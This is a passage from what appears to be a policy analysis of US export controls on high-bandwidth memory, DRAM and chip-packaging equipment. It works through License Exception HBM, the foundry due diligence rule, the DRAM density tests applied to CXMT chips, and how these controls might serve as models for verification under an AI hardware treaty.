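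A Chinese buyer may therefore have a better chance of getting fast HBM inside an American processor than on its own. Loose stacks would help Huawei and other Chinese designers complete their own accelerators, which BIS said it wanted to slow, while a finished H200 keeps the buyer dependent on an American supplier. The new policy sets its limits by processing performance, so it seems not to help anyone applying to export memory alone.

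The rule of 19 November 2026 also appears to have left the definition unchanged. BIS listed no change to HBM in its summary, and Morrison Foerster reports that the advanced computing foreign direct product rule still applies worldwide. The new rule added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States. BIS placed this requirement in the part of the regulations from which it had excluded HBM in 2024, so a loose HBM stack shipped to a packaging site in Malaysia probably still needs no licence unless a Chinese-headquartered company is behind the order.

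## Counting memory stacks through packaging plants

License Exception HBM, which BIS created in the December 2024 rule, sometimes lets a company send older HBM to a packaging site in China without applying for a licence, provided that someone accounts for the stacks afterwards. In January 2025 BIS added a separate rule under which packaging contractors vouch for the size of the processors they package and for whether the packages contain HBM. BIS wrote both to stop diversion, but an agreement that counted AI hardware would need similar records.

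### Which shipments qualify

The exporter must have its headquarters in the United States or in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes South Korea and Japan. Its ultimate parent company also can't be based in Macau or a D:5 country. All three HBM manufacturers meet both requirements.

To qualify for the exception, the memory must have a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, because BIS regarded anything denser as too sensitive to ship without a licence. An HBM2 stack at 307 gigabytes per second must therefore cover more than 93 square millimetres, an HBM2E stack at 410 gigabytes per second more than 124, and an HBM3 stack at 819 gigabytes per second more than 248. The exception probably applies to little besides HBM2.

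The company that designed the finished device must buy the stacks itself, and the exporter must ship them directly to the packaging site. BIS thought distributors posed a greater risk of diversion, so it barred sales to them. It also barred intermediate recipients, except companies that the packaging site hires for freight forwarding or customs clearance. The exception does not restrict where the designer is headquartered, so as worded, a Chinese designer could qualify unless other rules bar it from receiving the memory, as they do Huawei.

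The exception covers old memory going into fairly modest chips. The site also cannot package the stacks at a facility that produces advanced-node chips in Macau or a D:5 country, and the finished device must stay below the performance thresholds for controlled AI processors unless a temporary general licence permits the work.

HBM shipped anywhere other than Macau and the D:5 countries usually needs no licence, so these accounts leave out stacks sent from South Korea to TSMC's plants in Taiwan, which do most of the world's advanced packaging.

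### Written confirmation or a count

The next step depends on who owns the packaging site. If the owner is headquartered in the United States, an A:5 country or an A:6 country (a shorter list that includes Taiwan), and its ultimate parent is not based in Macau or a D:5 country, BIS accepts the site's written confirmation to "the producer of the chips" that it packaged the HBM and sent it to the named designer. The site's location doesn't matter, so an American company's packaging plant in China qualifies.

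Any other site has to send the finished devices back to the exporter. The exporter counts the stacks inside them, compares the total with the number it shipped, and then forwards the devices to the designer. BIS's introduction to the rule describes the exception as covering sites that US or allied companies own and operate. But the regulation itself allows this return route for "any other packaging site", which seems to include Chinese-owned ones.

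| | US- or allied-owned site | Any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Where the finished devices go | To the designer | To the exporter, then to the designer |
| Evidence | The site's written confirmation | The exporter's count of stacks in the returned devices |
| Stated tolerance | None | 1 percent |
| What BIS receives | A copy of the confirmation, if it asks | A copy of the count, if it asks, and a report of any unresolved gap above 1 percent |

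BIS gets no routine figures from either route. If the numbers match, the record stays in the exporter's files.

### A shipment of 10,000 stacks

Suppose a Korean memory maker sends 10,000 HBM2 stacks to a Chinese-owned packaging site, which mounts four beside each processor. If nothing went wrong, 2,500 devices would come back. The memory maker receives only 2,470, which contain 9,880 stacks:

(10,000 − 9,880) ÷ 10,000 = 1.2 percent

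The gap is above 1 percent, so it counts as a red flag. The memory maker cannot forward the 2,470 devices to the designer, or send any more HBM to that designer or that site, until it resolves the red flag.

The site might say that it ruined 30 devices during assembly. If the memory maker accepts this explanation, shipments resume and BIS may never hear about the gap. If the memory maker cannot resolve the matter, it has 60 days from finding the gap to send BIS a report. The report gives the shipment date, the quantities sent and returned, the designer, the site's name and address, the end use, and the steps taken to find an explanation. Filing the report does not resolve the red flag, so shipments presumably remain stopped.

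If 9,900 stacks had come back, the gap would have been exactly 1 percent and would not have raised a red flag, because the test applies only to discrepancies above 1 percent. The test also covers surpluses. If devices containing 10,150 stacks came back, the site or the designer would appear to have another source of HBM.

For a million stacks, the 1 percent tolerance is 10,000, enough for 1,250 accelerators with eight stacks each, as in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, or 2,000 with five each. Those processors use memory too dense for the exception, so these figures would apply only if a treaty extended the tolerance to current HBM. A site that received a million stacks in a hundred batches of 10,000 could also lose 99 from each, or 9,900 in total, without having to report it, because no batch's losses would exceed 1 percent. BIS set no cumulative limit, and a treaty would probably need one.

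BIS expected about ten notices a year under the exception, few enough for officials to investigate each one. But officials would not learn how many gaps exporters had found and resolved themselves.

### The January 2025 foundry rule

A stack of HBM needs a processor beside it, and BIS's January 2025 Foundry Due Diligence Rule concerns the processor. A foundry is a plant that makes chips to other companies' designs. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, the rule followed the discovery that chips TSMC had made for a Chinese company called Sophgo were Huawei's Ascend 910B processors. The article quotes a letter in which John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies from TSMC.

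A foundry can't always tell how powerful the finished device will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that a customer can order a fairly small die and then hire a packaging contractor to build it into a device that exceeds the limits. BIS had already told foundries to treat a device with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a red flag. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also be powerful enough to need a licence.

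BIS therefore told foundries and packaging contractors to presume that any advanced logic chip is a controlled AI processor. A data sheet is enough to rebut this if the chip comes from one of 33 approved designers, such as Nvidia or Apple. It is also enough if the designer is "authorized", a temporary status for companies based in Taiwan or certain friendly countries that agree to give the foundry information for BIS.

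For other designers, the January 2025 rule relied on the company that packaged the chip to attest that it was small enough. That company could be the foundry, if it packaged the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or one of 24 approved contractors, including ASE, Amkor, Samsung and TSMC.

The attestation covers the total number of transistors in all the advanced logic dies in the package. The contractor can estimate the number for each die:

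transistors = die area × transistors per square millimetre for that manufacturing process

Two 200-square-millimetre dies, made by a process that fits 80 million transistors into a square millimetre, would have an estimated 32 billion transistors in total. A package combining them with HBM would exceed the 30 billion limit, but one without HBM would pass in 2027 under the higher limit. The estimate may be well above the true number, so a result below the limit is safe. In close cases, the contractor can run standard software on the design file to get a better figure.

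The contractor thus has to establish whether a package contains HBM, but it doesn't have to record how many stacks.

Every quarter, a foundry that makes controlled or presumed-controlled chips for authorized designers must tell BIS who the designers are, which products it sold them and how many. It also fills in a questionnaire about each designer. The questions include whether the company has no website, whether the country code of its phone number doesn't match its address, and whether it is paying more than the market price. BIS gave foundries this job because only a few of them can make such chips.

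Approved packaging contractors file no regular reports. A company that applies to join the list must keep records and agree to let US officials visit and check its compliance. BIS itself chose the first 24 after reviewing public and other information available to the government, and the rule does not state that they agreed to such visits.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Foundries had to comply with the foundry rule from 31 January 2025, but within months it was unclear whether BIS would enforce it. Tom's Hardware reported that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but Morrison Foerster describes that announcement as applying to the AI Diffusion Rule.

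The confusion probably arose because the foundry rule's worldwide licence requirement was in a paragraph that belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule. If BIS was not enforcing that paragraph, a foundry might presume that a die was a controlled processor and still need no licence to send it to many countries. In his letter calling for enforcement, Moolenaar complained that it was unclear whether TSMC could export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without making the checks.

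Chip designers who wanted to remain authorized originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval, and their status would then last only another 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. The agency wanted more time to process applications and expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

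On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that advanced chips going to overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed a licence, according to the law-firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). About a week later, a Republican and a Democratic senator asked the administration to stop contract chipmakers such as TSMC from making AI chips for these subsidiaries, the Taipei Times reported in *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026).

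The rule of 19 November 2026 kept the presumption and made it harder to rebut. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule narrowed the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. In *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, published in the South Korean trade paper Electronic Times, 이 (2026) reports that the change sharply reduced the "fast track" through approved packaging contractors. It was meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. 이 adds that the change could hurt Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies, which had used the fast track to handle foreign designers' orders quickly.

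As of early December 2026, the foundry rule is in force in a stricter form. How strictly BIS applied the rule between May 2025 and November 2026 is much less certain. BIS's published rules include no figures for the quarterly reports it received or the attestations it checked.

### Scrap, yield and self-reporting

The return route under License Exception HBM provides the only numerical check on memory stacks in either scheme, and the exporter carries it out. The exporter has a commercial reason to accept the result, because a red flag stops its sales to that customer. BIS did not specify how to count stacks sealed inside a package. An exporter could X-ray the devices or multiply the number of devices by the number of stacks in the design, but multiplying would not detect dummy stacks. The exception doesn't require serial numbers either, so the exporter doesn't have to show that the returned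 stacks are the ones it sent.

Scrap is a bigger problem, because the exception compares shipments with the stacks in finished devices and has no separate category for stacks that crack during assembly or packages that fail their tests. A site that scrapped 2 percent of its stacks and diverted none would raise a red flag with every batch, and the exporter would soon get used to hearing that the missing stacks had broken. A site that broke 0.5 percent and diverted 0.7 percent could give the same explanation for its 1.2 percent gap. The exporter could demand the broken stacks back, but the exception does not require it to. A treaty could require sites to keep their scrap until an inspector had counted it.

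The exception also sets no deadline for returning the devices. Until they come back, the exporter cannot tell whether the remaining stacks are in storage or have gone elsewhere. An inspector would need a fixed date on which to count everything at the site, including unused stacks and half-finished packages.

US- and allied-owned packaging sites face no such count. BIS trusts them because of who owns them, and it trusts the foundry rule's approved contractors because it has vetted them. This is a reasonable way for an export control to sort low-risk customers from high-risk ones, but it would be hard to carry over to a treaty, where each government would regard its own companies as the trustworthy ones. The consent to site visits is a more useful model, although the visitors would have to come from a body that all the parties accepted, as inspectors do under nuclear safeguards.

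The two schemes also keep separate records. Foundries report some processor sales to BIS, while memory exporters keep stack counts in their own files. The packaging site handles both products, but neither rule requires it to report how many of each it received. If it had to declare how many processors and stacks it received, used, scrapped and still held, an inspector could compare the figures. A site that had packaged 10,000 processors with eight stacks each should have used 80,000 stacks. To hide any stacks, the site would have to falsify records that its memory supplier or foundry could contradict.

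## Controls on the DRAM chips that go into memory stacks

A country's HBM output is limited by how many dies its DRAM plants can supply, however many bonders it owns. A wafer 300 millimetres across holds roughly 600 dies of 100 square millimetres, enough for 50 stacks of 12 layers if every die is good. Stacking also increases losses, because one bad layer can ruin the other eleven. If each layer has a 97 percent chance of working, about 69 percent of 12-layer stacks will work. At 89 percent per layer, only about a quarter will.

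US rules reach DRAM production mainly through end-use controls on Chinese plants that make "advanced-node" chips, a category that includes some DRAM. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its rules on foreign-made tools for Footnote 5 entities to any plant making advanced-node logic or DRAM, whether or not the plant is on the Entity List. The advanced-node definition therefore restricts what others may supply to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker. It does not make CXMT's own chips illegal, although Tom's Hardware's *China's memory maker CXMT reportedly violates U.S. export rules* described one of them that way.

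### Why BIS gave up on half-pitch

The 2022 limit for DRAM was a half-pitch of 18 nanometres. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighbouring lines in a repeating pattern on a chip. BIS explained in December 2024 that manufacturers could raise memory density substantially without crossing this limit by using a more compact cell or by stacking dies.

The first method is easiest to see with numbers. Engineers describe the size of a DRAM cell as a number of squares, each with sides equal to the half-pitch:

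cell area = number of squares × half-pitch²

The usual layout takes six squares, so a cell at 18 nanometres covers 0.00194 square micrometres. A newer layout takes four. At 19 nanometres, just outside the 2022 limit, a four-square cell would cover 0.00144 square micrometres, a quarter less than the six-square cell at 18 nanometres. Tom's Hardware reported that CXMT had presented an 18-nanometre design with four-square cells at IEDM, a conference on chip research.

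Half-pitch also depends on which lines one measures. TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, classes CXMT's G4 generation as 16-nanometre. According to its measurements, which the industry forum SemiWiki reposted, three sets of lines in the chip repeat every 29.8, 41.7 and 47.9 nanometres. Their half-pitches are 14.9, 20.9 and 24.0 nanometres, and only the first is below 18 nanometres. BIS did not mention this problem, but it is another reason to prefer a test based on area.

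### A DDR5 chip under the new tests

The December 2024 rule replaced the half-pitch test with two others. A DRAM chip counted as advanced-node if its cell area was below 0.0019 square micrometres or its memory density was above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. BIS defined cell area as the wordline spacing multiplied by the bitline spacing (wordlines and bitlines are the two sets of wires that cross at each cell). Memory density is the device's capacity divided by its footprint.

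CXMT's G4 chip shows how the tests worked in practice. TechInsights' *China Enters 2025 with Big Memory Breakthroughs* reported finding it in a Gloway memory module, the first time anyone had seen this generation on the market. Each die holds 16 gigabits and covers 66.99 square millimetres:

cell area = 41.7 × 47.9 = 1,997 square nanometres, or about 0.0020 square micrometres

density = 16 ÷ 66.99 = 0.239 gigabits per square millimetre

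CXMT's most advanced product on sale fell outside the new definition, even though BIS had said it did not intend to change the current effect of the controls. The product's memory cell was slightly too large for the first test, and its die was not dense enough for the second.

BIS found the mistake within weeks. It had taken both numbers from an industry roadmap, which gave 0.00194 square micrometres and 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre for an 18-nanometre chip. In January 2025 BIS acknowledged that the roadmap described a theoretical model and that real chips differed from it. For example, the six-square formula gives a cell of about 0.0015 square micrometres at 16 nanometres, but the G4 chip's actual cell is 30 percent larger.

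The January rule raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. The G4 die meets both tests. CXMT's previous generation, at 18 nanometres, probably also meets the cell-area test. According to SemiWiki's repost, the G4 cell is 20 percent smaller than its predecessor, which implies an area of about 0.0025 square micrometres for the older cell. Exporters had to comply with the December tests from 31 December 2024 and with the corrected ones from 31 January 2025, so the December tests applied for about a month before the correction.

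### A memory stack under the same tests

A stack is far denser than a flat chip by this measure because each layer adds capacity without adding to the footprint. Eight stacked dies with the capacity and area of the G4 chip would hold 128 gigabits over the same 66.99 square millimetres, a density of 1.91, more than six times the December limit. Real HBM dies would hold somewhat less because their vias take up space, but the stack would still be well over the limit.

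Stacking can make even old DRAM count as advanced. TechInsights' *CXMT CXDQ3A8AM-CG 2x nm 8 Gb DDR4 SDRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* gives CXMT's first DDR4 die a cell area of 0.0045 square micrometres and a density of 0.102. A single die doesn't count as advanced under any version of the tests. A stack of eight would have a density of 0.82, and a stack of two would be just dense enough to reach the January limit.

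For comparison, the table includes two 16-gigabit dies. TechInsights' *SK Hynix D1a EUV 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM Transistor Characteristics* measured one at 52.61 square millimetres, and Choe (2025) put the other, from Samsung's D1b generation, at 36.68 square millimetres. The two stacks are hypothetical.

| Device | Cell area (µm²) | Density (Gb/mm²) | December 2024 tests | January 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
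| CXMT's first DDR4 die | 0.0045 | 0.10 | Outside | Outside |
| CXMT G4 DDR5 die | 0.0020 | 0.24 | Outside | Covered |
| SK hynix D1a DDR5 die | – | 0.30 | Covered | Covered |
| Samsung D1b LPDDR5X die | – | 0.44 | Covered | Covered |
| Eight of CXMT's first DDR4 dies, stacked | 0.0045 | 0.82 | Covered | Covered |
| Eight G4-sized dies, stacked | 0.0020 | 1.91 | Covered | Covered |

The December rule set the density limit in gigabits, but it also included a note that mistakenly told exporters to measure density in gigabytes, which are eight times larger. An exporter who converted between the units would have reached the right answer, but one who compared the numbers directly would have divided the eight-layer stack's 16 gigabytes by 66.99, got 0.239, and concluded that the stack was below the limit. Its density was actually more than six times the limit. BIS changed "gigabytes" to "gigabits"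 in January.

The density test still has one weakness, because the note measures a packaged chip by the footprint of its package, which is larger than the die inside. A 16-gigabit chip in a package of 80 square millimetres or more would not exceed 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. This makes no difference for the G4 chip, which the cell-area test covers whatever the size of its package.

In January BIS also added a third test, which covers any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias (TSVs). Its only explanation was that it wanted to be sure of covering all the chips it had intended to. The test is probably most useful when one plant makes the wafers and another stacks the dies, because the first plant's unstacked dies may not be dense enough to be controlled but already contain the vias. An inspector under a treaty could also use the vias to tell wafers meant for HBM from wafers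 meant for ordinary memory, which is otherwise hard to do before stacking.

The new definition may also affect packaging plants. Under the half-pitch test, stacking probably fell within the exclusion for back-end work, but now several ordinary dies can count as one advanced-node device once they are stacked. A company selling a bonder to a Chinese HBM plant therefore has less reason to assume that the exclusion covers the sale. BIS did not discuss this consequence when it changed the definition.

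### Equipment for DRAM capacitors

A DRAM cell stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, which manufacturers build by etching a deep, narrow hole and lining it. Smaller cells need narrower holes, and the insulator in them needs a higher dielectric constant (a measure of how much charge the capacitor can hold) to make up for the lost area. In December 2024, BIS added equipment for etching and lining these holes to the control list.

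The etching entry, in ECCN 3B993, covers tools that cut holes in insulating material when the holes are less than 40 nanometres wide and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. It exempts tools for wafers smaller than 300 millimetres. The same ECCN covers tools that deposit insulators with a dielectric constant above 35 in features more than 50 times as deep as they are wide. A stricter entry in 3B001 raises the dielectric constant to 40 and the depth-to-width ratio to 200, which BIS associated with future three-dimensional DRAM.

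Only the 3B001 entry is subject to a country-wide control. BIS thought the 3B993 tools had legitimate uses in older chips, so whether exporting them requires a licence depends largely on the buyer and what it makes. Whether a plant gets its capacitor tools can therefore depend on whether it meets the advanced-node definition.

The deposition entries may also be narrower than BIS intended. Read literally, they exclude tools that inject exactly two metal precursors (the chemicals that form the film), because they cover only tools that inject "more than two metal precursors", but BIS's explanation refers to materials that need two.

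HBM and DDR5 need the same capacitors. A treaty that counted the machines used to make them would therefore measure a country's capacity for all kinds of advanced DRAM, which is a poor guide to its HBM output.

### CXMT's legal status

The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. In February 2026 it issued and then withdrew a version of the list without CXMT, and by June the company was back on it, as DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026) reported. The list mainly affects the Pentagon's own purchasing and the willingness of American companies to buy from CXMT. It is not an export control, so it does not create a licence requirement for exporting tools to CXMT.

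BIS left CXMT out of the 140 additions it made to the Entity List in December 2024. Whether it has listed the company since is less certain. The January 2025 rule made the omission less important, because a plant that makes G4 chips now faces many of the same restrictions on foreign tools as a Footnote 5 entity. However, a supplier to an unlisted company has to work out what each plant produces, which is harder than checking for a name on a list.

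### Korean-owned plants in China

The definition applies regardless of who owns a plant. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and a die as dense as the company's D1a chip counts as advanced-node wherever it is made. Samsung's main Chinese plant, in Xi'an, makes NAND flash memory, so it matters less to HBM.

The US government gave both companies a temporary exemption for their Chinese plants in October 2022. A year later it made the plants "validated end users", which could receive approved equipment without individual licences. In 2025 BIS revoked that status with effect from 31 December and reportedly replaced it with annual approvals, starting with 2026. The plants could keep running, but the companies had to plan long-term investments with approval for only one year at a time.

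In July, Chen (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls* that Samsung and SK Hynix were replacing some Chinese-made tools with equipment from South Korea, the United States and elsewhere in case US controls tightened.

An agreement limiting each country's capacity would have to specify whether the Wuxi plant counted towards China's total or South Korea's. Counting by location is probably safer, since a government can seize a plant on its territory more easily than it can move one.

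### CXMT's progress with HBM

EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* reported in December 2026 that CXMT had sent engineering samples of HBM3E to two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, in October. The article put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. At those rates, CXMT would need 2.3 to 3.5 times as many attempts as SK hynix for each usable product. The figures deserve some caution because EconoTimes gave no source and did not specify whether they refer to dies or finished stacks.

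Downing (2026), in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. The memory could come from an undisclosed manufacturer or from a stockpile of dies bought earlier, which would eventually run out.

A wafer shortage does not seem to be holding CXMT back. EconoTimes reports that CXMT's three main factories each process about 100,000 wafers a month. If CXMT used a tenth of that combined total for HBM, got 50 potential stacks from each wafer and lost three-quarters of them, it would still make 375,000 stacks a month, enough for almost 47,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. This rough calculation suggests that CXMT could produce substantial volumes even with a poor yield, once it had enough stacking equipment and customers accepted the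 product.

### How much of the delay the controls explain

CXMT was behind Samsung, SK hynix and Micron long before the controls. SemiAnalysis dates the venture to 2016, when the entrepreneur Zhu Yiming and the Hefei city government launched it without a DRAM cell or manufacturing process of their own. The three established companies by then had four decades of patents and investment, so any newcomer would have needed years to catch up.

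CXMT kept advancing under the controls, and its 16-nanometre G4 chip reached the market more than two years after BIS set its limit at 18 nanometres. TechInsights, cited by Electronics360, estimates that CXMT is three years behind the market leaders, which began mass-producing 16-gigabit DDR5 in 2021. The gap looks longer when measured by line width, since Li, a trade reporter, dates Samsung's and SK hynix's first 16-nanometre DRAM to 2016. SK hynix started volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, about two and a half years before CXMT sent out samples. That gap is close to the one in DDR5, but it will keep growing until CXMT can produce HBM3E in volume.

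If the controls had especially hindered HBM production, CXMT would probably be much further behind in HBM than in ordinary memory. So far, the evidence that it is remains weak. It is also still early to judge, because BIS did not specifically target HBM production until December 2024, and CXMT may have bought some of the necessary tools before then.

The case that the controls have slowed CXMT depends more on its manufacturing process, but its handicap there comes mainly from an earlier restriction. The Dutch government has withheld extreme ultraviolet lithography machines from China since before October 2022. SK hynix used such machines for two of the layers in its D1a chip. CXMT has to make its HBM3E with older deep ultraviolet equipment, which generally means more steps and more chances for error. Its G4 die takes about 1.8 times as much silicon as the leaders' D1b dies for the same capacity.

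Commercial choices may also have played a part. CXMT had revenue of 269 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026 and became profitable, according to EconoTimes. Ordinary DRAM was selling so well that CXMT gave up potential sales with every wafer it used to practise making HBM. The import controls strengthen the incentive to make HBM, since T-Head and Cambricon have more reason to accept an inferior Chinese product when they can't freely buy a Korean one.

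The controls probably explain some of CXMT's low yield and rather less of its late start. A more confident estimate would require separate figures for losses in the DRAM wafers and losses in stacking, but CXMT's reported yield either combines the two or omits one.

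## Which packaging tools are listed and which are not

To turn DRAM wafers into HBM, CXMT needs machines to make the vias, thin the wafers and stack the dies. In December 2024 BIS put two kinds of etcher and one kind of package-design software under a country-wide control for China. It left out bonders, grinders and most of the other machines used in the process.

Many of those machines are nevertheless on the Commerce Control List, in the "anti-terrorism only" tier, so the common description "uncontrolled" is not quite accurate. A seller normally needs no US licence to send one to China.

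### The etcher that makes the vias

The first entry, 3B001.c.4, covers equipment designed to etch through-silicon vias if it etches silicon at more than 7 microns a minute, keeps variation in etch depth across a wafer to 2 percent or less, and produces vias at least ten times as deep as they are wide.

BIS chose the ten-to-one ratio because it believed the figure described vias in advanced packaging but not those in older processes. A via 50 microns deep just meets the condition if it is 5 microns wide, but its ratio is only 5 if it is 10 microns wide. The entry does not mention HBM, so it can also cover etchers for interposers. For example, a 10-micron via through an interposer 100 microns thick has a ratio of 10.

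The other two conditions reflect the speed and yield that high-volume manufacturing needs. At 7 microns a minute, a 50-micron via takes just over seven minutes, and all the vias on a wafer form at the same time. Uniform depth matters because the grinder must later stop just short of the copper. If the depths varied by much more than 2 percent, which is 1 micron for a 50-micron via, the grinder would reach some vias while others were still well below the surface.

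A slower machine could still etch the same vias. At 3.5 microns a minute, a plant would need about twice as many etching chambers as at 7, which would require more money and floor space but no new technology. The entry therefore does more to raise a Chinese plant's costs than to stop it from making vias.

Some slower etchers fall under other entries. A via etcher usually cuts a deep hole with straight walls by switching rapidly between a gas that removes silicon and a gas that coats the walls, so the 2023 entry for directional etchers with fast gas valves may cover it. In December 2024 BIS added a looser version of that entry to ECCN 3B993, which has no country-wide control. The looser version covers etchers with slower valves (up to 500 milliseconds instead of 300) and fewer temperature elements (10 instead of 20). An etcher that fits none of these descriptions probably falls under 3B991,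 the broad entry in the anti-terrorism tier, so similar-looking machines can be in three different tiers.

The via entry does not specify what size of hole an exporter should use to measure the etch rate. Etching usually slows as a hole gets deeper, so a machine could exceed 7 microns a minute in a shallow hole but not in a deep one. The sensible reading is that a machine is covered only if it meets all three conditions in the same via, but the text does not say so. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the limit on variation as "less than 2%", while the entry includes exactly 2 percent.

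BIS reviews applications for these etchers case by case unless an end-use or end-user rule also requires a licence. It also added them to a temporary general licence for supplying Chinese manufacturers that make equipment or parts at the direction of US and allied companies. That licence is due to expire on 31 December 2026.

### The etcher that reveals them

The second entry, 3B001.c.3, covers etchers for via reveal, the step after grinding that exposes the copper ends of the vias. It applies to directional dry etchers with at least two independent radio-frequency power sources, at least two independent gas sources and two features specific to via reveal.

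One of these features is "process uniformity tuning", which compensates for the uneven thickness that a grinder leaves. If 3 microns of silicon remain over the vias at the centre of a wafer and 5 microns at the edge, removing 5 microns everywhere would leave the central vias sticking out 2 microns further than those at the edge. A tuned etcher therefore removes more at the edge. The other is endpoint detection, which lets the machine stop at the right moment.

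The entry has no numerical limits on speed, accuracy or via size. BIS explained that manufacturers need the four features to reveal vias in high volume and at a high yield. It also said that the newly revised parts of 3B001 cover equipment used exclusively or designed specifically for advanced-node chips. This machine does not seem to fit that description, because makers of image sensors and other older products also use vias. BIS did not explain why those makers' etchers would lack the four features.

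The entry is also fairly easy to avoid on paper, because it covers only dry etching. A wet etcher or polisher that removed the same silicon would be outside it. A plant that switched methods might lose some yield, but it would not need a licence for the reveal tool under this entry.

This still differed from the 2022 and 2023 lists, because BIS described the machine as a tool for packaging chips. BIS did not explain why it put this back-end step under a country-wide control but left out bonding.

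### Software for designing packages

The third entry, 3D992.b, covers electronic design software for combining several dies in one device. The entry applies only to software that offers floor planning (deciding where each die goes) and lets engineers design or simulate the dies and the package together. Engineers need this because a layout that works for a single chip can fail once its signals have to cross an interposer.

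BIS described the target as software for advanced packaging that supports complex three-dimensional floor plans and simulates signal loss and electromagnetic interference. But the entry doesn't require three-dimensional layouts or either type of simulation, and it sets no minimum for the number of dies, the density of their connections or their performance. A company could use the same program to combine two old chips in a cheap sensor. BIS did not say how the entry would separate that work from the design of an AI accelerator.

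The control can also affect software already in China. In the same rule, BIS clarified that a software key, which unlocks a program or renews permission to use it, has the same classification as the program. If a Chinese company bought package-design software in 2023 and needs a new key every year, the seller now needs a licence to send the next one, whereas an etcher that arrived in 2023 will keep working as long as its owner can maintain it.

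This makes software a useful target for export controls if customers can't get a pirated copy or a Chinese substitute. Software would be a poor item for an international agreement to count, because one copy can serve many designs and copying it leaves no customs record.

### Bonders and grinders in 3B991

Most other packaging machines fall under 3B991 or under no equipment entry. 3B991 covers etchers, deposition tools and lithography machines, and also has a short group of paragraphs on "the assembly of integrated circuits".

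The assembly paragraphs are older than the HBM controls. BIS reprinted the entry in full in December 2024, but the only change it described was adding 3B993 and 3B994 to the heading's list of stricter entries that take precedence. Much of the text seems to date from the Cold War. The entry exempts some mask-making equipment that was on the market before 1980, refers to "unembargoed" circuits, and gives beam-lead and tape bonders as its examples of machines that make several bonds at once.

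An American bonder that fits no entry is classified as EAR99, so it also normally needs no licence for export to China. The classification matters more for foreign-made machines going to Footnote 5 entities, which are listed organisations subject to special rules on foreign chipmaking equipment. Those rules cover 3B991 equipment but not equipment that fits none of the specified entries. They require no licence for a 3B991 machine shipped from a country in group A:5, which includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. They mainly affect shipments from places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and only if the seller is headquartered outside a list of exempt countries.

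Entries 3B993 and 3B994 fall between 3B991 and the country-wide entries. 3B993 includes the DRAM capacitor tools, and BIS created 3B994 for similar reasons. Neither entry lists bonders or grinders, but a few packaging tools could still meet one of their technical descriptions, as some via etchers do.

### Lining and filling the vias

After etching, a chemical vapour deposition tool usually lines the via with oxide. ECCN 3B991 covers many of these tools because it includes those that operate below 100,000 pascals (slightly less than atmospheric pressure), but it excludes the type the industry calls low-pressure systems.

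A sputtering tool then adds a thin metal barrier and a first layer of copper. In sputtering, charged particles knock atoms off a block of metal and onto the wafer. The entry covers magnetically enhanced sputtering tools with built-in load locks, the small chambers that let wafers in and out without breaking the vacuum.

Copper plating tools, which fill the rest of the via, do not appear in 3B991. The only plating paragraph in 3B001 is still the one for cobalt. A supplier therefore needs a country-wide licence to ship a fast via etcher to a Chinese HBM plant, but normally does not need one for a copper plating tool. BIS may have left the plating tools out because ordinary chips also have copper wiring, but it did not give a reason.

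### Thinning and cutting

The paragraph on thinning covers equipment "specially designed" for backside processing of wafers thinner than 100 microns "and the subsequent separation thereof". A grinder built to thin HBM wafers to 50 microns or less fits the first part well. One built only for interposers might not, because finished interposers are about 100 microns thick.

The second part is harder to interpret. "Separation" could mean cutting the wafer into dies, which would cover some dicing saws, or taking the wafer off its carrier, which would cover debonders. The "and" might also mean that a machine has to do both backside processing and separation, in which case the paragraph would not cover an ordinary grinder or a saw that only cuts.

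No control paragraph specifically covers temporary bonders, which attach the wafer to its carrier before grinding. A maker could argue that these machines handle the wafer while it is still thick and do not process its back side.

A note to the entry excludes single-side lapping and polishing equipment for wafer surfaces, which covers most of the polishers that could expose the vias in place of a reveal etcher. A Chinese plant can therefore probably buy a polisher for this step more easily than a good reveal etcher.

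### Stacking and joining

The first of the two descriptions of bonders in ECCN 3B991 covers computer-controlled die bonders with a stage that moves more than 37.5 millimetres in each direction and a placement accuracy finer than 10 microns. HBM bonders should easily meet both conditions, because they have to reach across a wafer 300 millimetres wide and the joints are only tens of microns apart.

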